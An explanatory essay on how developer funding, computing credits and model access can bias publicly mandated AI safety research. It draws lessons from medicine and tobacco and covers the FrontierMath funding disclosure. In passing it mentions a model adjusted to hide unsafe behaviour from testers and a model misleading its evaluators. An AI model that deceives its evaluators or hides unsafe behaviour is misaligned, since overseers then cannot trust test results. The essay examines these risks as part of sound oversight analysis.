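# Separating publicly mandated AI safety research from its sponsors' commercial interests

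## Who mandates, funds and hosts AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or escape the control of the people running it. Others look for better methods in areas such as alignment (making a system pursue the goals that people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside the network that produces a model's answers). Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do this research, as do developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

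AI safety research is publicly mandated when a government, legislature or international body commissions it or assigns an institution to do it for the public. The findings inform decisions in which developers have a lot of money at stake, such as whether a law should restrict a new model. The same developers supply much of the money, computing power, expertise and access that the research needs. Separating the research from their commercial interests means arranging that supply so that it does not steer the findings.

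### Where a public mandate comes from

The acts that create a mandate differ mainly in how hard they are to undo, and a statute is the hardest. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would write into law the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It was still a bill in July 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, argued for a statute in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, saying that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency and that the work needs continuity.

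An institute's remit is easier to change, because the government of the day writes it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of a government department, has such a remit. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's task as studying the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. The American centre has had three names since 2023, and the first change, in June 2025, removed the word "safety".

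A government can also commission a single report, in which case the commission ends when the report is delivered. The White House told the news agency AP that President Trump has ordered a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*).

Internationally, the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts once a year, excluding military uses. Any slant in that research can reach the panel's report even if every member is impartial. The resolution encourages companies to help pay for the panel's work, provided that the contributions are public.

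A mandate establishes who investigates a question and on whose behalf, but the investigators often lack the legal power to demand what they need to answer it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that developers have no legal duty to listen to the American centre, and that the British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. Both rely largely on what companies agree to give them.

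### How developers support the work, and what would stop if they withdrew

A sponsor supplies money, computing power, model access or staff for research done by others. A host is an organisation where research happens and that employs the researchers or controls their workplace and data. An evaluator is an outside organisation, such as the American non-profit METR, that tests a developer's models or safety practices. A single company can sponsor a university project, host its own safety team and be tested by an evaluator at the same time.

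The simplest form of sponsorship is a grant. A company pays for a project directly or puts money into a fund that chooses projects. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, contribute to the Alignment Project, a research fund of the UK institute. The UK government describes the fund in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers who lose a grant lose the money for salaries, students and their next study, but they can look for another funder, whose money would pay for the same things.

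A company that pays a fee is buying a service, usually an assessment of its own product. An evaluator that loses the client loses the income, and often its access to the model at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI systems still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" seems too strong, since Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities found by the publicly funded British institute. The claim is more plausible as a description of the commercial market for assessments, where companies choose their own evaluators.

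Private donations can also link research to a developer's finances, though less visibly. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. Some of these donors may hold shares in a developer, as early investors or former employees. If their gifts stop, the recipient loses funding just as a grant holder does when a grant ends. The amount these donors can give also rises and falls with the company's valuation, whether or not they ever express a wish about the research.

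Computing credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models or machines, can be very large. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, alongside up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At face value, the companies' contribution could be twice the state's. Valuing credits at face value probably overstates the contribution a little, since it reflects what customers pay, and supplying the credits may well cost the companies less. Still, if the credits stopped, the lab would have to buy the same usage at full price, or move to other models and repeat any work that depended on the first ones.

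Whether this creates a problem depends on what the lab studies. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says the lab will examine risks that could arise from increasingly powerful AI, but that further details of its remit have yet to emerge. If the lab used a company's model to spot outbreaks, it would be a customer receiving a generous discount, but it would be judging its supplier if it had to report how much the same model helps someone design a pathogen.

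Model access is a separate route, although it often comes together with credits. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade body techUK, describes the biosecurity package as covering both. In the most limited form of access, a researcher types questions into the product that any customer can use. Deeper forms include seeing a model before its release, testing it with its safeguards switched off, and examining its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. When access ends, the researcher loses the object of study, and an unreleased model is not available anywhere else.

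A developer also has records of what people ask its models to do, of attempts at misuse, and of failures that never became public. An outside researcher without these records can still probe a model and show what it can do, but won't know what it does in practice or how often.

The remaining routes involve people. One is secondment, in which a company's employee works temporarily for a public body or research group while remaining attached to the company. Seconded employees bring knowledge that papers tend to leave out, such as how engineers actually train a model and where the safeguards are weakest, but they take most of it with them when they leave. Eastern Eye reports that Google DeepMind is to contribute expertise and research support to the biosecurity lab. This may or may not involve secondments.

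The prospect of a job at an AI company can create a conflict of interest without any formal agreement. The average stipend of a computer science PhD student is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the experts the American centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. When those tours end, AI developers are obvious next employers for people who have spent two years testing their models. If companies stopped hiring such people, current studies would not suffer, but the researchers would lose a possible future salary, which lists of grants and gifts don't show. People also move from companies to public bodies. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the American centre, previously led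 work on alignment at OpenAI, and a public body that refused everyone with such a background would turn away much of the relevant experience.

### Why the dependence is hard to avoid

University researchers once needed this less. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) was enough to train a language model, according to Transformer. In 2025, training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, took more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars in computing and a team of expensive engineers.

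Companies produce most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, uses a list of notable models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but companies would still far outnumber universities even if many entries were changed.

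Developers also disclose less about how they build their systems. They did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check companies' safety claims.

Public budgets are small by comparison. The British institute had £66 million for 2025/26 and was due to receive £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, according to its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). The Treasury has since added £120 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column published shortly before that increase, calls the institute the best-funded agency in the world for testing the most advanced models. The American centre receives $10 million a year, which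 AP puts at about an eighth of the British figure. Obernolte's bill would double that sum, but he thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

Even if all of the extra £120 million arrived in a single year, the British institute would have about £180 million, which is in the range Transformer gives for the computing cost of one frontier model. A public body therefore cannot realistically build its own frontier model to study instead of a company's. The institute may still be able to afford to test models, because testing one costs far less than training one.

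Researchers can partly avoid depending on developers for access by studying models whose weights are public, which anyone with suitable hardware can examine without asking for permission. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted release of the weights was the second most common form of release in 2025, after paid access through a programming interface. It also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Much alignment and interpretability research can use models like these, but they are less useful for answering questions about a particular company's newest system, which public institutes very often ask.

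The benefits to researchers of joining a company can also be exaggerated. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

### Access dependence

Access dependence is researchers' reliance on a developer's permission to use the models or data they need. More public money can replace a grant, fee or donation and pay for computing time and better salaries, but it cannot give researchers access to an unreleased model if its owner refuses.

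In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the British government "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had worked out what that meant. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials asked for the model weights and the companies refused. Weights are a developer's most valuable property, the companies had spent heavily on protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would have invited requests from others. The government dropped the request once it became clear that it could run its planned tests through a chat interface. Officials also believed it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing all access.

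Testing on the companies' own computers also raised the worry that staff who could watch the tests might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, and that the institute would keep classified information out of the models.

The companies had a serious security argument, since stolen weights would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and the deal on logs kept information about the tests away from people with a motive to misuse it. These restrictions should not be read as suppression of findings, but the research could still go only as far as the companies allowed. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could happen only inside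 the companies. He also said that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with them, which is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A law requiring developers to share information would weaken that pressure, because researchers could then insist on access without having to stay on good terms with the companies.

Without such a law, a public body that refused all company support would stay independent of the companies but could study only products already on sale. One that accepted everything offered would see much more, but on terms set by the companies it is supposed to examine. Most real arrangements fall between these two, so it matters which separations in each one protect the findings without cutting researchers off from what they must study.

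## Conflicts of interest and how sponsored research drifts

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine, where researchers took company money long before AI safety research existed. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished two kinds of interest. A primary interest is what a professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money. *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest* (Steinbrook, 2004) quotes a definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one.

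The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, published *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* in 2009. The report kept Thompson's two interests but defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. This wording is harder to misread. Someone could answer Thompson by saying that her judgement has never been influenced, but that doesn't answer the 2009 definition, because the risk exists as soon as she receives the money.

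Suppose a researcher who owns shares in a developer tests whether its model gives dangerous advice about pathogens. Her primary interest is finding out whether it does, and her secondary interest is the value of her shares. She has a conflict of interest before she runs any tests, and she still has one even if her report is completely fair. Saying so describes her situation and doesn't accuse her of anything.

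*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, sets out the committee's framework. Besides money, secondary interests include promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate within limits. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, although the committee did not think it more corrupting than the other interests.

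People told they have a conflict of interest often ask to be judged on their actual work instead. The committee answers that outsiders usually cannot tell what someone's motives are, and that investigating them would be slow and intrusive. Few people can judge a technical result, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This is a considerable problem in AI safety, where hardly anyone outside a company can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

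The severity of a conflict depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the sum is large relative to the recipient's income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the recipient has a lot of discretion. The harm is greater when many people rely on the finding and nobody independent reviews it. By these criteria, a student with a one-off credit to study an old model has a mild conflict, while an evaluator that has earned half its income from one developer for years, and whose verdict nobody else can check, has a severe one. Small sums are not automatically safe, since the committee cites research suggesting that even small gifts can sway people without their noticing.

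### Bias, misconduct, capture and appearances

Bias is a distortion in judgement, and it can occur without a conflict of interest. A researcher with no company ties may be so sure AI is overhyped that she reads every ambiguous test result as reassuring.

Misconduct is a breach of professional standards, such as deleting the test runs in which a model behaved badly. Once money has distorted a judgement, the National Academies consider the violation "no longer principally a conflict of interest" and say it requires different procedures, such as those for scientific misconduct or kickbacks.

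A public body as a whole can be captured, meaning that it gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees, perhaps because it hears from that industry every day and hardly ever from the public. A testing institute that has stopped proposing tests that AI developers dislike would be captured even if none of its staff owned shares in those developers.

An appearance of impropriety arises when a reasonable outsider would doubt someone's impartiality, whether or not anything affected it. The head of a public inquiry creates one by going on holiday with a developer's chief executive a week before publishing, even if they never discuss the inquiry. NIH's *Being Transparent About Conflicts of Interest* (2016) warns that the appearance of a conflict can do as much damage as an actual one. The 2009 committee disliked rules against merely "perceived" conflicts because people always judge conflicts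 from outside, without knowing the motives, and a loose rule would let uninformed suspicion count against proper conduct. The two positions are compatible if the test is what a reasonable person would think after learning the relevant facts.

Evaluators can also face a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties clash. An evaluator who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen should inform the public but also avoid spreading instructions. Withholding details for that reason is not a conflict of interest, but it makes secrecy harder to assess, because a developer can have sincere security reasons for secrecy and also benefit from it.

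### How research drifts, stage by stage

Drift is a gradual shift in research towards a sponsor's interests without any explicit request. Researchers may adjust their work to what they think a sponsor will like, but drift can also happen without anyone adjusting. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and doesn't interfere in their work. The money helps their careers, some become editors and reviewers, and their approach spreads. In heart research, for instance, drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective.

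Sponsored research can start to drift when the research question is chosen. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on inactivity as a cause of obesity. Such research can be sound and still draw attention away from sugar. Similarly, an AI developer could fund a dozen projects on how users misuse chatbots and none on whether it releases models too early.

Cost can also narrow the questions researchers study, even without pressure from a sponsor. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 study, by their estimate, of how people interact with AI, but could not run it after losing a major grant.

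Sponsors' interests can also influence study design. In one internal study, Meta counted benefits to well-being as significant at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold that lets through about one in ten results when there is no real effect. Its collaborations with academics on the 2020 US election, which looked for possible harms, corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result no longer counted as significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that benefits had been held to a less strict standard. In AI safety, an evaluator testing whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack might give them two hours with it instead of two weeks. Both designs are defensible, but the shorter test is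 less likely to detect an effect.

There are documented cases of AI developers withholding data, such as their refusal to give the British government their model weights. Matias and Epps (2025) write in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* that OpenAI also withholds its records of how people use its products. They consider these records the most valuable resource for research on chatbots and mental health.

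The data that companies do share may be faulty. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for a dataset. They had already produced several papers from it when they learned that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Nothing indicates that Meta intended this, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

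Interpretation can drift even when the data are complete. If a model finished 12 of the 30 steps in a simulated cyberattack, one report could state that it failed to carry out the attack, and another that it completed 40% of the steps unaided. Both would be accurate, but a minister would probably react to them very differently.

At the publication stage, a company can release the studies that went well and shelve the others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, although they think the company has probably tried some. The best-known AI case is the dispute over how the researcher Timnit Gebru left Google. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models, while Google has maintained that she resigned. Both accounts involve a fight over a paper, so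 the case is better evidence that companies contest publication than of who was right.

Silence is the hardest stage to detect because it leaves no study to examine. Four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality devices, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have protected minors' privacy. In a hypothetical AI case, a company hires an evaluator to test a model's hacking skills, and the evaluator notices the model misleading its testers. The evaluator leaves this out of the report because it is outside the agreed scope and the contract is up for renewal. The British officials' wish to keep developers friendly is a documented pressure towards silence, though it does not show that they withheld anything.

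### The funding effect in medicine

The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to favour their sponsors more often than other studies do. Researchers look for it by collecting trials of similar treatments, dividing them by who paid, and comparing the outcomes. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, medicine suits this method because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within a field are often uniform enough to combine.

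*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, is the main synthesis of the evidence. It covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Its main measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled | Cochrane's rating of the evidence |
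|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not given |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did too. That is a moderate increase, and many sponsored studies still have results that are unfavourable to the sponsor.

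Careless methods do not seem to explain it. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship produces a bias that standard checks miss. Choices such as which rival drug to test against, and at what dose, could have this effect even in a study that passes those checks.

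The row on harms is the most relevant to AI safety, but it is also the weakest. Its interval is consistent with sponsored studies reporting favourable safety results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. The medical evidence for a funding effect is therefore mainly about whether products work, and citing it as proof that sponsors distort findings about danger overstates what it shows.

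### The tobacco industry's research council

Tobacco offers better evidence of intent, because the companies' internal documents became public. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, since research could prolong doubt about the link between smoking and disease. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, and that the industry said it had spent more than $300 million through the organization over about 40 years.

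The council's nominal safeguard was a scientific advisory board of outside experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) described how the companies' lawyers bypassed that board in the 1970s and 1980s by making "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations whose work might help defend the industry in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a JAMA analysis of the documents, concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the selection of outside projects, contrary to what the industry had told the public. The companies used the results for publicity, to divert attention from the dangers of smoking, and to influence policymakers, sometimes covertly.

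The tobacco industry dissolved the council only when a court settlement forced it to in 1998. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a 2006 ruling then barred US tobacco companies from rebuilding the council in any form.

Tobacco industry research funding still goes mostly to subjects other than health. Braun and colleagues found 3,186 papers with tobacco industry funding from 2008 to January 2022, 37% of them paid for by China's state tobacco company. Chemistry was the most common field, and public, environmental and occupational health accounted for under 2% of the subject listings. This is weak evidence of drift in the choice of research questions, because a company that grows and processes a crop has ordinary reasons to fund chemistry.

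The tobacco case shows that an industry can run a large research programme as a legal and public relations defence, even when the programme has a genuine board of experts. It does not establish how often sponsors do this. No comparable documents about AI developers' safety grants appear to be public, and the tobacco documents came out only through leaks, lawsuits and congressional inquiries.

### What researchers have measured in computing and AI

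In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that the two serve similar purposes, such as making a company look responsible and influencing what academics study. The paper predates today's AI safety institutes. Because it compares strategies, it can show that a company has the means and a motive to influence research, but not that the funding changed any finding.

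Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received the company's funding or fellowships through open competitions. But when Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Facebook or Meta as a funder. They also found authors who reported industry funding but declared no competing interests in the same paper. They attribute this to lax norms and do not suspect deliberate concealment.

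The gap suggests that researchers under-report their ties, but it does not measure how often they do so. It compares a count of people with a count of papers, and some grant holders will have published several papers while others published none. Databases also miss some acknowledgements.

Some AI safety researchers doubt company research. Three of Bo and colleagues' 17 interviewees questioned its rigour or neutrality. One, a policy manager at a non-profit, said that companies have business incentives to make their models seem extremely robust. Other interviewees valued companies' data and talent. The interviewees volunteered for a project about research with human participants, so their opinions show that the worry exists within the field but provide little evidence of how common or justified it is.

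Nobody seems to have measured a funding effect in AI safety, and the method used in medicine would be hard to copy. Researchers rarely repeat the same test on the same model under different sponsors, and models change every few months. It is also less obvious which findings favour the sponsor. A trial showing that a drug is dangerous hurts the company that makes it, but a test showing that an AI model is good at hacking may either hurt its developer or earn it a reputation for having the most powerful model on the market.

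### Does company money make safety findings less reliable?

Those who think so can set out their argument in five premises.

1. *A developer gains or loses money depending on what safety research finds.* This is plain when the question is whether a product should go on sale. It is much less so for basic work on how networks represent information.
2. *The developer influences which research happens.* It chooses whom to fund, and it can stop providing money or access later.
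3. *The research leaves room for judgement.* National Academies note that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. AI safety has few settled methods, so the room is large.
4. *That room works in the sponsor's favour.* Either researchers shade their judgements or the sponsor has selected people whose judgements already suit it. Medicine and tobacco supply evidence for this, but AI safety has little of its own.
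5. *Review and replication do not correct the tilt.* In medicine the standard quality checks missed it, and in AI few outsiders have the access they would need to repeat a test.

If all five premises hold, developer-funded findings are less reliable on average than those the same researchers would have produced with the same access but a different funder. The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least direct support.

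Sponsored studies may report better results because sponsors choose promising work to fund. The Institute of Medicine accepted this as a possible explanation of the pattern in medicine, since companies do not fund trials unless they see a reasonable chance of success. Selection does not so easily explain conclusions that go further than the results support, which Cochrane found more often in sponsored studies. The Institute of Medicine also reported that company-sponsored reviews of evidence tend to reach favourable conclusions even when their own findings are unfavourable. Selection can also bias the evidence as a whole. If a developer funds ten sound projects because it expects them to be reassuring, each one may be accurate, but a person who reads all ten will still come away with too optimistic a view.

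Developers can also reply that they want safe products. A model that leaks customers' data costs its maker money, and a catastrophe would harm the company along with everyone else. Some founders of these companies were worried about advanced AI before they had products to sell.

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the US National Cancer Institute once invited tobacco companies into the group planning research on a less hazardous cigarette, because it assumed that they wanted safer products and knew things it did not. That assumption is most plausible where a company can afford the remedy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos companies and Exxon both detected serious harms early, but no remedy would have preserved their profits, and they kept the findings to themselves. By the same logic, developer-funded research on how to fix a fault deserves more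 trust than developer-funded research on whether a model should be on the market at all.

Public and philanthropic funders also have interests. A government that has promised growth from AI may not welcome an alarming report, and a foundation set on preventing catastrophe may not welcome a reassuring one. Cochrane's comparison group consisted of studies with other sponsors, so its figures measure the difference between funders, not how far either is from the truth. These interests are a good reason to doubt that public money is neutral, but a weaker defence of company funding, because a developer has the most direct stake in verdicts on its own products. Funders with different interests should also err in different directions, which lets readers compare their findings, unless the donors' wealth depends on a developer too.

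Refusing company money has drawbacks. The Institute of Medicine linked academics' industry ties to greater research productivity, but also to less data sharing and the withholding of negative results. It acknowledged that the evidence on conflicts of interest is limited and mostly observational. A randomised experiment with environmental auditors in India is a rare exception. Some prominent physicians think the concern is out of proportion to the evidence. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute firewall between companies and universities, because academics would lose data they cannot get elsewhere.

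The objections weaken the argument but do not refute it. Company funding is still a reason to expect some bias in the sponsor's favor across a body of research, though the size of that bias is unknown, and to look for independent confirmation where the sponsor has the most to lose. It is not enough reason to dismiss a particular finding.

### OpenAI's mental health grants

In December 2025 OpenAI announced up to $2 million for studies of AI safety and well-being, including mental health. Matias and Epps, who study AI and developmental psychology, agree that society urgently needs such research and that OpenAI suggested some good ideas. But they call the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company commits a token sum to research that cannot succeed because the company withholds what the research needs.

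OpenAI's individual grants run from $5,000 to $100,000. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. Strong studies of mental health harms need large samples, clinical patients and support for participants at risk. The critics also object to the timing of the announcement, which came a week after OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that the company was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

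Matias and Epps overstate the problem when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. A few thousand dollars could pay for a useful test of how a chatbot answers scripted messages from a person in crisis, but not for a study of whether chatbots raise their users' risk of suicide, and OpenAI's liability may depend on that second question. The programme could therefore drift towards minor questions because of its budget alone, whatever OpenAI intends, and the critics take no position on its intentions.

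Their point about trust is stronger. In their own research, grieving families who blame technology companies refused to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. A researcher who accepts a $5,000 grant could therefore lose access to the people she most needs to interview, and could give opposing lawyers a reason to question her testimony.

Matias and Epps want AI companies to commit 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. They borrow the figure from the Human Genome Project, which set aside that share for ethical, legal and social questions in 1990. This would address the complaint about the size of the grants. It would also leave many more researchers relying on company money, so the independence of their work would depend on who chose the recipients and whether developers also had to open their records.

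## Disclosure and what it cannot do

Disclosure means publishing who supported the research and what the researchers or their institution stand to gain from its findings. Institutions often adopt it before any other safeguard because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to turn down money. Other safeguards also depend on it, since an institution can't ask a researcher to step aside over a conflict it doesn't know about.

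A useful disclosure statement names the payer, the amount and the period, so that readers can judge how severe a conflict is. It should also set out the conditions of the funding, such as who owns the data, what the researchers may publish, and the extent of any right of review the sponsor has. A company that can only check a draft for trade secrets has much less influence than one that can ask for changes or delay publication.

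The statement should also list shareholdings and the institution's own ties. A professor may have no links to any company while her university is negotiating with an AI developer for a new laboratory.

Disclosing a financial interest does not remove the incentive it creates. A researcher who announces that she owns shares in a developer still gains when their price rises. Her readers also don't learn how far to correct for the conflict. If she rates a model's risk as low, they cannot tell whether someone without shares would have rated it low, medium or high.

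### FrontierMath and its funder

In November 2024 the non-profit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of hard, unpublished mathematics. The problems had to be unpublished because a model that has seen a problem in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. FrontierMath measures capability, not safety, but governments rely on Epoch's expertise. Epoch's clients include the UK's technology department and the EU AI Office.

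On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which it said had solved just over 25% of the problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that other companies' models and OpenAI's earlier ones had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The paper's four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

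In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch posted an objection on the forum LessWrong, titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. The contractor believed that most of them had concluded nobody outside Epoch would see their work. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

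Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch had asked for this before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

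Epoch's accounts of what it told the mathematicians differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, without naming the lab. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that contributors who explicitly asked had learned of OpenAI's involvement. Both men called the handling a mistake. The contract does not fully excuse it, because Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

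The acknowledgement of 20 December was accurate and named the payer, but it left out the facts that mattered most for interpreting o3's score, which were that the company reporting the score owned the test and had most of the answers. The other details came out later, but one is still missing.

| Item | When Epoch published it | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | December 2024 | OpenAI |
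| Conditions | January 2025 | OpenAI owns the problems and has most of the solutions |
| Control over publication | January 2025 | Epoch may publish scores, but needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role |
| Period | Later, on its funding page | 2024/25 |
| Ties to other developers | Later, on its funding page | Contracts with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic |
| Shareholdings | Later, on its funding page | Some of its funds are in AI and chip stocks, with no companies or sums named |
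| Amount | Not on its funding page | None |

Because the amount of OpenAI's contract is undisclosed, readers cannot tell how much Epoch AI depended on it financially. One commenter on the LessWrong post used job advertisements and likely payments per problem to estimate that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI (2026) reports spending $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, which implies about $3 million in 2024. The contract could therefore have been worth anything from about a seventh to two-thirds of a year's spending. Epoch AI's *Funders* page gives the exact amount of an October 2026 donation from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $22,732,096, but no amounts for company contracts.

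### Did OpenAI's access affect the scores?

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing, and others thought it covered too little. A developer with the answers can test dozens of experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, so the problems can shape a model that never trains on them. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

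*Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* reports that the released version of o3 scored 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own result has several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also tested a version with more computing power than the one it released. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the original presentation was "manipulative and disgraceful". The undisclosed terms justify his demand for details about the business arrangement, but they are not evidence that OpenAI trained on the test.

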